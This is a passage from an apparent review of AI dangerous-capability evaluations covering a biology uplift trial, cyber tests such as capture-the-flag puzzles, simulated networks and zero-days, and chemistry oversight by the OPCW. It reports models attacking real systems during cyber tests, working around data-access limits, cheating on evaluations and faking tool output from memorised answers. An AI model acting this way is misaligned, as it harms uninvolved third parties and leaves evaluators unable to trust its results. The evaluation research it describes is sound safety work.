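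Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. This step is purely computational, so AI should be good at it. In the original data, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them appeared to have requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle.

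Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. They reclassified each person by what they used in their last attempt. By this count, 27 people had used the wrong pieces and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. The 12 who did were 41 percent of this group, compared with 21 percent of the original 56.

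The correction from 56 to 29 is convincing, because requesting the right material along with several wrong ones doesn't show that a person knew which to use. It also fits the original paper, where Hong and colleagues noted that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for this task. The 41 percent figure is much less certain. Rodriguez and colleagues call it a possible maximum and acknowledge that people who chose the wrong DNA, who were probably weaker on average, might have failed at the bench anyway. If none of those 31 people would have succeeded with the right plan, the success rate among all 60 would be 20 percent.

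Recoding by the last attempt could also raise the figure. Someone who used the right DNA but failed because of poor technique might have wrongly blamed the plan and switched to other pieces. The recount would classify that failure as bad planning. If ten of the 31 had done this, the rate would be 12 out of 39, or 31 percent. The sample is also small, and a 95 percent confidence interval for 12 out of 29 runs from about 26 to 59 percent.

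These counts cover only the AI group. Showing that bad advice explains why the two groups did about equally well would require the same recount for the internet group, where 14 people completed the task without any AI advice. Perfect advice might have raised the AI group's success rate to about 32 percent, compared with 18 percent for the internet group. This estimate assumes that all 60 people would have used the right plan and that 41 percent of them would have succeeded, so that about 25 of the 77 completed the task. That would have been a substantial benefit, but more than two-thirds of the AI group would still have failed, and those who succeeded would still have had to produce the virus.

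When a plan fails early at the bench, the failure reveals little about the later steps, and tests without human participants have a similar problem. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) scores AI models on planning this kind of work, and its simulator stops at the first error that would block the experiment. Its developers warn that the result does not show whether the later steps would have worked.

The reason for the failures matters because one possible obstacle is already becoming less of a problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to show more uplift. SecureBio has some stake in this because it writes tests of AI knowledge, and the trial had cast doubt on how much such tests reveal about practical help. But its claim is easy to check, because anyone with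 the chat logs can put the same questions to a newer model.

### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

Sceptics have long pointed to failed weapons programmes, including the Soviet factory that needed years of hands-on help, as evidence that written instructions are not enough. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn to handle liquids or keep a sample sterile in days with a teacher and weeks without one. Learning to follow a whole protocol and recognise common faults takes weeks to months, while learning to diagnose an undocumented fault takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm does not require it.

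Most of the disagreement depends on that last claim, which is hard for outsiders to assess because defending it in detail would help attackers. The claim that basic skills are easy to learn is easier to check. Jia and colleagues cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering living things. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly all of those students had teachers and classmates to guide them, which a lone attacker would lack.

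The Active Site trial is more informative because nobody taught the participants. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, a task that Hong and colleagues had considered a test of skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. They write that the success rate was much higher than anticipated, although their sample-size calculation had assumed 53 percent. On this evidence, lack of training does little to stop someone who needs only one or two basic techniques.

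The low completion rate supports the sceptics. Failing any one task was enough to stop a participant, and more than 90 percent of both groups failed at least one, even with a working laboratory, all the materials and simplified versions of some tasks. However, an attacker might have more than 156 hours and be more determined than a student paid by the hour.

Brent and McKelvey concluded in 2025 that models could already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons. The trial is the closest thing to a public test of that conclusion, and its results do not support it for ordinary beginners. It provides little evidence about people with more training, who would be better at noticing wrong answers and asking the right follow-up questions.

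Automation may also let some people avoid the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports a test in which a language model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. The robot succeeded in all three runs, after people had returned error messages to the model so it could correct its code. With only three runs, the true success rate could be below 40 percent. Somebody also has to own such a robot and load it correctly. But this one procedure did not require a person with practised manual skills, so tacit knowledge is a less dependable barrier for anyone with access to automated equipment.

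### Repeating the trial

Active Site says in its plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that it is committed to repeating the study as models improve. It also says that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. A repeat of the same size would have the same weakness. If 6.6 percent of people finish without AI, and AI raises that rate by the 1.42-fold gain that the statistical model estimated for a typical task, the formula given earlier implies that a trial would need nearly 1,200 people in each group to detect the effect. Detecting even a doubling would take about 250 in each group.

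Changing the task would be cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. If more time or a somewhat easier task let 30 percent of the control group finish, about 180 people in each group would be enough to detect a 1.42-fold gain. The organisers would have to keep the task harder than the one in the Los Alamos pilot, which was too easy to show much difference.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published lessons from one of the trial's authors (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million. Two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and such benchmarks often become too easy for new models within months. The author considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Timing is an even harder problem, because AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing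 a model and releasing it, and developers launched four new frontier models while this trial was running.

The author therefore proposes running benchmarks on each new model and large trials about twice a year, using the trials to check what the benchmark scores mean in practice. The Los Alamos researchers similarly suggest using a large trial to find exactly where AI helps people, then building a cheap test of those points. Under either plan, a company would sometimes learn months after releasing a model that it helped beginners more than the company had thought. The company could then tighten the safeguards if it runs the model on its own computers, but a model with published weights would need the trial before release.

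## Cyber evaluations, 2023 to 2026

The laboratory trial with novices occupied four people for more than a year. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its hardest hacking test twelve times on one model in four days. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $168.

Cyber testers can work quickly because their targets are disposable copies. They can also quickly check whether a claimed break-in works. An expert may need weeks to find a way into a program, but running the finished attack on a copy usually takes minutes. Checking a model's laboratory advice takes far longer, and nobody should try the most dangerous instructions.

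Participants in the laboratory trial had to carry out a model's advice themselves, but in cyber, a model connected to a computer can enter the commands itself. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that novices and technical users alike found the harder hacking puzzles very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no security training can now solve all of those puzzles by handing them to an AI agent, a program that lets a model act on a computer. Most cyber tests therefore measure what the model achieves alone.

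### How security engineers settle a claim

Security engineers had rules for judging claims about software flaws long before AI models could find any. They first require a reproducible demonstration, so whoever reports a flaw supplies code or exact steps that trigger it in a named version of the software, and someone else repeats them. This shows that the flaw exists, but only in the configuration tested. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common web browser and wrote a working attack. But the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage, so a real attacker would usually need a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

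The software's maintainers then try to confirm the report. They know which behaviour is intended and which versions share the faulty code. Their confirmation is strong evidence because they have little reason to exaggerate a fault in their own product, though a denial is weaker evidence for the same reason. Once they confirm a flaw, it normally gets an entry in a public catalogue, and they write a fix.

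Engineers also rate how serious the flaw is, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. The score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how much the attacker gains. In version 3.1, a flaw that gives anyone on the network complete control of a machine, without a password or any action by a user, scores 9.8. The same flaw scores 8.4 if the attacker must already have access to the machine. Because each score comes from answers to fixed questions, two engineers who disagree can see which answer they disagree about. The base score measures severity rather than risk, because it leaves out the likelihood of an attack.

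The last rule, coordinated disclosure, covers when to publish. The finder tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to release a fix, often 90 days, before describing the flaw in public. Irregular followed this rule and withheld the technical details of the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found. Readers must therefore wait for the best evidence. In the meantime, a finder can publish a digital fingerprint of the report, which reveals nothing about its contents but can later prove what they were. Biologists have no comparable arrangement. Nobody can repair a weakness in human immunity within 90 days, so a dangerous finding may never become safe to publish.

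### Capture-the-flag puzzles

The first cyber tests of language models mostly used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's tests, says these puzzles were attractive because a computer can grade the answers and public competitions provide a human baseline, the time the first team took to solve each puzzle. But players post their solutions online, where models can learn them. AISI first commissioned its own puzzles, because it thought it knew better than competition organisers which risks to test, and later began adapting public ones.

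AISI's collection has grown to 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as working out how a program works without its source code. AISI reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, the best models passed most of them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average scores of 71.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This lead is small, given that AISI had earlier reported 73 percent for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks.

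For a human baseline, AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses these times to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 and the second by nearly 6.

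In spring 2026 the tasks became too easy for this method. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, testers need some tasks long enough that it succeeds less often. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after AISI lifted its cap on how much text the model could process. Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could do only 80 percent of all such tasks would still have about a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶) of being able to do all six in a random selection.

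Evaluators also need to check the tests that a model passes. AISI found that models sometimes tried to cheat on its tests, so a correct answer alone does not prove that a model has the skill being tested.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares models on a combined scale. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, CAISI explains that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points ahead should solve about 91 percent. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The comparison helps a government judge how far one country's models trail another's, but it does not show how dangerous either model is.

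### Simulated company networks

A real intrusion combines dozens of steps across many machines, so testers began building "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing protected data, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

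In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the models. If they were equally good, Mythos Preview would still lead by at least that much about 18 percent of the time.

Counting steps gives testers a rough measure of how far a model got when it fails to finish an attack. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compared a new Chinese model with the leading American ones. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so Kimi K3 was further from completing the attack than 17 out of 32 steps suggests.

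The Last Ones is weakly defended, and its designers planted the weaknesses that a model needs to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model had to find a way in that the designers had not intended. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

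GPT-6.2 Astra got into the network on all 12 attempts, in a median of 15.4 hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished but typically took 42.6 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes suggest, at 95 percent confidence, that it would succeed on this network at least 78 percent of the time. That figure does not apply to other networks, because all 12 attempts were on the same one.

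AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer. Some press coverage compared the fastest run, just over five hours, with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares attacking a network with building one. A proper baseline would be the time a skilled human team needs to break in.

The result also has an important flaw, which AISI disclosed. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold in the network. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models can move through a network, but weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

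### Unknown flaws in real software

A simulated network contains only what its designers put there, so evaluators next tested models on real products. Irregular's FrontierCyber consists of 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Each has a goal that testers can verify, such as gaining control of a program, but no planted flaw and no prescribed route. Some require a zero-day, a flaw that the maintainers do not know about. Others can be solved with a known flaw in a realistic setup.

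GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found several zero-days, including one that let an attacker run commands on servers running a widely used database system. Testers reproduced that flaw in several versions of the database, including the latest.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
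| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty and does not report how long people take to solve them. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so specialists' predictions of difficulty are evidently not a reliable guide to how well a model will do.

A zero-day comes with a crude human baseline, because everyone who had examined the software either missed the flaw or kept quiet about it. Nobody knows how much effort that represents, and it could range from many expert years for a popular database to almost none for an obscure phone component. Irregular's account gives no severity scores and mentions no confirmation from maintainers, which is normal while disclosure is under way. For now, outsiders have to rely on the word of Irregular, which did this work with OpenAI.

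### Designing a test from a threat model

As the tests multiplied, security specialists asked what decision each one was supposed to inform. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs, which later became Irregular, proposed designing each test around that decision. The tester first establishes who will use the result and what for. The tester then describes the threat model and a specific scenario, identifies the ability that would make the critical difference to the attacker, and sets the level at which that ability becomes dangerous.

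In a running example from Gekker and colleagues, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried only about insiders, who already know the system and can log in, so testing how well the model gathers information about a target from outside would be a waste of effort. The ability that matters is moving from one machine to others inside the network. Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at code that does this and causes damage 10 percent of the time.

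The same method exposes tests that measure the wrong thing. Several research teams had used puzzles from a well-known student competition, but some of these test general computer science and have little to do with security. The human baseline can also mislead, because a puzzle that requires a computer to try millions of combinations has a long first-solve time even if the human team saw the solution at once.

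Gekker and colleagues also objected to marking every test pass or fail. A model that does 90 percent of a task and then gets stuck scores zero, yet it may be very useful to a person who can finish the task. They recommend pass-or-fail marking when the threat is a model acting alone, and credit for separate steps when the threat is a model helping a person.

Having experts agree on the threshold while designing a test is meant to prevent arguments about it once the results come in. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the top level of its safety framework, shows how hard this is. One way for a model to meet it is to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI concluded that Zero Energy supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful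 attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be accurate, because a well-designed but unmonitored network is a different target from the best-protected products on the market. The experts would agree on what the model did in each test but could still disagree about what counts as "hardened", which the threshold should have settled beforehand.

### Defenders, known solutions and complete attacks

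The people who build cyber tests are often their best critics. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that gave the correct answer to a public puzzle without opening the file it was supposed to examine. The model wrote out a command and the output it would have produced, including the answer, which it must have learned in training. Testers can reduce this problem by writing private puzzles, but they can't be sure that the training data contained nothing similar.

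Results from 2026 have largely answered this objection for the strongest models. A model cannot have memorised an unpublished flaw, or a route that Zero Energy's designers did not know existed. Memorisation may still explain some scores on older public puzzles, and some of the 86 FrontierCyber successes may have relied on known flaws.

The absence of defenders is a more serious weakness. According to AISI, its earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. Zero Energy added automated controls, but still had no security team to notice an intruder and respond. This matters because a model in a test can fail repeatedly without consequences. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker caught with probability q. The chance of eventual success is

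P = p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)]

If defenders never catch a failed attempt and there is no limit on attempts, a model that succeeds on only 10 percent of attempts will eventually get in. If defenders catch half of all failures, its chance of getting in falls to about 18 percent.

The best public evidence suggests that models are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100 percent of the time at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52 percent on evading defences, compared with 51 percent for the older model. AISI calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for that network, because a success there proves that the ability exists, but the result does not set a floor for how a model would do against a company that actively defends its systems.

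Finding a flaw is also only one part of an attack, as the browser example shows. An attacker has to choose a target, get in, reach something valuable and use it before anyone intervenes. The cyber ranges partly answer this objection because they require a long sequence of steps. Evidence from outside the tests is stronger. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* discusses a state-linked campaign that Anthropic detected, in which people set the goals and a Claude-based system did most of the work of exploring networks, exploiting weaknesses and collecting data. The consulting firm Booz Allen has cited the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as the first complete AI attack in the real world, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen has an interest in alarming customers, but the incident is not in doubt. It is no longer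 reasonable to say that models can find flaws but not use them, though how often they would succeed against an alert defender remains unknown.

RAND adds that testing only for attack capabilities leaves out what defenders gain from the same models. For example, AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of their own research platform, and fixed several problems. The benefit depends on defenders having the time and staff to make repairs, and an attacker needs only one flaw that they have not yet fixed.

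### Tests that reached real systems

Gekker and colleagues had recognised that a test without internet access is unrealistic, because real attackers have it, but that a model with access can look up the answer. In the summer of 2026, testers learned that a model with access could also attack people who had nothing to do with the test.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents by searching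 about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered in August that it had missed a set containing a fourth. It widened the search to 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an automatic filter had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

AISI had deliberately connected the models it was testing to the internet. Its *Incident Report* explains that it tested under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to see whether criminals could misuse the models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI had run one puzzle 122 times with several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's finding that models had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*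 (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around limits on access to data, and exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server. Federal, state and local agencies in the United States ran some of the sites involved. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins, but it imposed a broader restriction this time, cutting off live web access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). AISI has also stopped giving models internet access by default in cyber tests, and it kept access off throughout the Zero Energy runs.

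These restrictions were justified, because the owners of the affected systems had never agreed to take part in an experiment. But the restrictions also make the evidence less realistic. A model cut off from the internet can't read a product's current documentation or download a tool, as any real attacker could. Testers could supply a saved copy of part of the web, but they would have to guess what the model would need. A model that fails an isolated test may have lacked the ability, or only a page that an attacker could find in a minute.

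## Chemistry evaluations, 2022 to 2026

Much of the public evidence about AI and chemical weapons consists of predictions, because a direct test would mean making a poison and giving it to something alive. A cyber tester, by contrast, can show that an attack works by running it on a copy of the target.

### The 2022 demonstration

Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published the best-known demonstration, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, in March 2022. Drug companies use generative models to propose molecules that might work as medicines, and they normally want to avoid toxic ones. Urbina and colleagues changed the settings of a commercial model so that it looked for toxicity instead. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its scientific advisers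 report that the model proposed tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, including some related to known chemical weapons.

Urbina and colleagues showed that specialists could use a tool for finding medicines to find toxic molecules instead, without entering a laboratory. They did not make any of the molecules or work out how to. They also understood the specialised model they used, so their result is a poor guide to what a beginner could get from a chatbot.

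A prediction of toxicity can also be wrong. The advisers cite a different toxicity model with an average "balanced accuracy" of 87 percent, which is the mean of the shares of toxic and harmless chemicals it classifies correctly. Suppose both shares are 87 percent, and 100 of 10,000 candidate molecules are toxic. The model would correctly flag 87 molecules and wrongly flag 1,287, so only about 6 percent of the flagged molecules would be toxic. A model steered toward toxic molecules should do better, because more of its candidates would be toxic. Someone would still have to make and test the molecules to find out which predictions were right.

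Chemists can reasonably disagree about what stops an attacker, and therefore about how alarming the demonstration is. A chemist who works on arms control may worry about new molecules, because inspectors rely partly on lists of known ones. The advisers estimate that thousands of possible relatives of known weapons fall outside current controls. A laboratory chemist may reply that attackers already have plenty of poisons to choose from and that the hard part is making one. The advisers also acknowledge that making a chemical weapon has historically required ingredients and equipment that are hard to get, as well as tacit knowledge of how to fix, improve and scale up a process.

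The laboratory chemist has the better argument about small groups, since they don't need a new poison. The arms-control worry applies more to a state that wants to evade inspectors and already employs people who could make the compounds the model generates.

AI tools now help with some of the steps that Urbina and colleagues left out. Software can suggest ways to make a molecule, which the advisers judge lowers the technical barriers to planning. Some "cloud laboratories" carry out experiments that customers submit online, and the advisers cite a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations that do this. A customer might never handle the chemicals, so authorities who watch for suspicious purchases could miss part of the activity. The advisers judge the direction of change, but measuring its size would take an uplift trial.

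### How rivals agree on what is in a sample

Chemists have a well-tested method for answering the narrower question of whether a sample contains a particular chemical. Its results have to be credible to governments that distrust one another, because a result may support an accusation that one of them has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997.

According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. They analyse two on site, keep five in case they need outside analysis, and give one to the inspected state, which can use it to check the result. For outside analysis, the OPCW sends portions to at least two independent laboratories, with a record of everyone who handles them. Slides by Atas show that each sample arrives with a control and a blank. The blank is a comparison sample that should not contain the chemical, so a laboratory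 that finds the chemical there has reason to suspect contamination.

The OPCW uses only laboratories it has designated for this work, and does not disclose which ones handle a particular case. Designated laboratories need outside accreditation and must keep passing proficiency tests, in which they receive samples without knowing which chemicals the organisers have added. The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), adopted by member states, gave laboratories 15 days to report. They had to identify each chemical by at least two techniques with consistent results, attach all the supporting data, and explain what they had compared the data with.

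The 58th test ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and used seven chemicals. The OPCW (2026) reported these grades for the 25 regular participants:

| Grade | Chemicals identified with sufficient data | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven | 12 |
| B | Six | 8 |
| C | More than the laboratory missed | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

A Hungarian laboratory reported all seven chemicals but received a D because its data were insufficient to support any of them. The same answers would have earned full marks on a multiple-choice benchmark for AI models, which doesn't score supporting data.

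The pass rule appears in the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). A laboratory must take part at least once a year, with limited exceptions, and its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. In effect, it can miss only one chemical in three tests. If each test had seven chemicals, a laboratory that correctly proved each one with probability r, independently and without false alarms, would pass with probability

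P = r²¹ + 21r²⁰(1 − r)

A laboratory that is right 90 percent of the time would pass only about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent accuracy, it would pass about 98 percent of the time.

In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran. Four were temporarily suspended, so they could not receive real samples. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) listed one suspension among 30 laboratories. The OPCW publishes each laboratory's grades by name, and in the 2026 list the grades of laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania did not meet the pass rule.

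No single country controls the tests. For the 58th test, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the results. Participants discussed the draft grades at a meeting and then had two weeks to comment and say whether they accepted them. Any laboratory that made an error must explain the cause and what it has done to correct it before it can enter another test.

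These rules make a finding hard to dismiss because governments accept the procedure before they know whom the result will embarrass. A government that rejects a finding has to explain why laboratories that passed the same tests as its own laboratories got the wrong answer. Preregistering a trial has a similar effect, but it binds only the researchers.

The laboratories know when they are being tested, so their grades show what they can do when they try, not whether they would report honestly in a politically sensitive case. Sending real samples to more than one laboratory helps guard against both dishonesty and mistakes. If two laboratories each had a 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting a chemical, and their errors were independent, both would do so in about one in 10,000 cases. But their errors may not be fully independent, because both could rely on the same faulty entry in a reference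 database.

The scoring penalizes false alarms much more than misses. Under the 1997 criteria, a laboratory lost a point for missing a chemical but failed the whole test if it reported one that was not there and could not have formed in the sample. The OPCW explains that a false positive could have far-reaching effects on international relations. AI developers made the opposite choice in 2025 and added safeguards because they could not rule out a danger. Both choices make sense, since a company can relax a filter later but a government can't easily withdraw an accusation of chemical weapons use.

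Agreement between laboratories can establish what was in the soil but not who put it there. Inspectors may also be unable to reach a site during a war.

AI evaluation teams could also be tested on their ability to find the right answers. Organisers of a chemical test know those answers because they chose the chemicals, but nobody knows everything a frontier model can do. An organiser could instead train a model to hide a particular skill, then give identical copies to several evaluation teams. Some teams might miss the skill, and others might report skills the model does not have. The exercise would show which teams were competent, though a team that found a planted skill might still miss one that arose by itself.

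### One category or two

Developers usually assess chemical and biological danger together. The Frontier Model Forum's example of a capability threshold covers both. OpenAI's safety framework has a single category for biology and chemistry, so the "High" rating OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent in 2025 applied to both, even though it described the possible harm as biological. The reporting guideline STREAM also covers both fields.

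The tests cover biology much more than chemistry. Only about a tenth of the questions in the WMDP benchmark are about chemistry. None of the new tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-6.2, such as the simulated laboratory project, measured help with chemical weapons. A "High" rating in a category that combines the two fields therefore gives readers little idea of how dangerous the model's chemistry capabilities are.

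In August 2026 a chemist who works on language models argued, largely because of scale, for treating chemical security as a field of its own. A pathogen can multiply after its release but a chemical can't, so the amount an attacker makes and releases limits the harm a chemical can do. If each infected person infects two others, an outbreak grows about a thousandfold in ten rounds of infection without further work by the attacker. Exposing a thousand times as many people to the same dose of a chemical would take roughly a thousand times as much. Moving from laboratory to industrial quantities is therefore a critical step in a chemical attack, and a test designed around pathogens may not cover it.

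The materials, equipment and existing controls also differ. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states must declare certain chemicals and facilities, and inspectors visit some of those sites. A useful chemistry evaluation would test whether a model helps someone get around such controls.

The chemist also objects to tests built from lists of dangerous substances. A model that knows a compound is toxic may be no help to anyone trying to make it. The danger depends on the ingredients, reaction, conditions, quantity and intended use, and changing any one can change the risk completely. A better test would measure abilities such as planning a synthesis, finding out why a reaction failed or increasing production. If most designers of "chem-bio" tests are biologists, they may not notice that the tests omit these abilities.

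There are also good reasons to evaluate chemistry and biology together. The fields share many laboratory techniques, and some threats, such as toxins from living things, belong to both. Testers can use the same software, security arrangements and grading methods, and they face the same problem of tacit knowledge in each field. A pandemic could kill far more people than a typical chemical release, which is a reason to devote more of the limited staff and money to biology. But it is not a reason to assume that a biology test measures chemistry capabilities.

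The combined category does little harm while a model has a High rating for biology and its safeguards cover chemistry too. It becomes a problem when a model is weak at biology but good at chemistry, since a mostly biological set of tests could miss the danger. The combined category also leaves a developer unable to tell whether its chemistry safeguards are too strict. Sharing teams and tools but keeping separate results for each field would avoid most of these problems at a modest cost, provided that chemists helped write the chemistry tests.

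### The OPCW's work on AI

The OPCW would be an obvious place to find such chemists. Its scientific advisers have followed computing and AI for more than a decade, and in October 2024 it held a conference in Morocco on AI with 190 participants. It then set up a working group of 15 people from its Scientific Advisory Board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. The group met during 2025 and produced the March 2026 report.

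Half of the report's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process states' declarations or train inspectors. The working group also wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, warn those companies about misuse, and work with governments on a list of warning signs. It does not recommend that the OPCW test frontier models for dangerous chemical capabilities.

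The working group does discuss "red-flag" tests, which developers would run before releasing a model to find out whether it could greatly help someone cause serious harm. The proposal comes from research on biological AI models, and the group suggests that something similar might suit chemical synthesis tools. Chemistry is again borrowing a method from biology, but this time the group says so explicitly, and chemists can adapt the test.

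One of the working group's recommendations resembles what Urbina and colleagues did. The group wants the OPCW to consider using AI to explore molecules related to known weapons and to look for ways to make weapons from ingredients outside current controls, so that inspectors can prepare to detect them. The results would be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it became public. The OPCW would have to protect the results at least as carefully as the samples it sends to laboratories.

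The group is more demanding about AI that identifies chemicals. It warns that an attacker could design a dangerous molecule that such a system would mistake for a harmless one, and it wants the OPCW and its designated laboratories to test new tools against reference standards. AI systems would then have to meet the standards of evidence that chemists already apply to one another.

The working group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but thinks it could contribute to certification standards. The OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presentation from the following month, leaves political questions to the Director-General and member states. This restraint probably makes it easier for rival governments to accept the technical findings, but it also means nobody at the OPCW has yet defined how much chemical help from a model would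 be too much.

In June 2026, the OPCW devoted its annual Seoul workshop to AI for the first time, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026). eHangzhou's *China to promote intl cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) reports that nearly 50 people from 31 countries attended a workshop in China on trustworthy AI in September, with lectures and tabletop exercises. The laboratory network shows that rival governments can agree on demanding technical tests, but a treaty supported those tests, and member states had already agreed on what the laboratories were looking for.

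## Reporting standards for capability tests, 2024 to 2026

The OPCW can fail a laboratory that names the right chemicals but sends too little supporting data, because governments agreed to that rule. In 2024 nobody had similar authority over AI developers, who decided for themselves how much to publish about a capability test. An industry association and a group of independent researchers wrote the first standards, which were voluntary. Governments became involved later and mostly gave advice.

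### Names for biological tests

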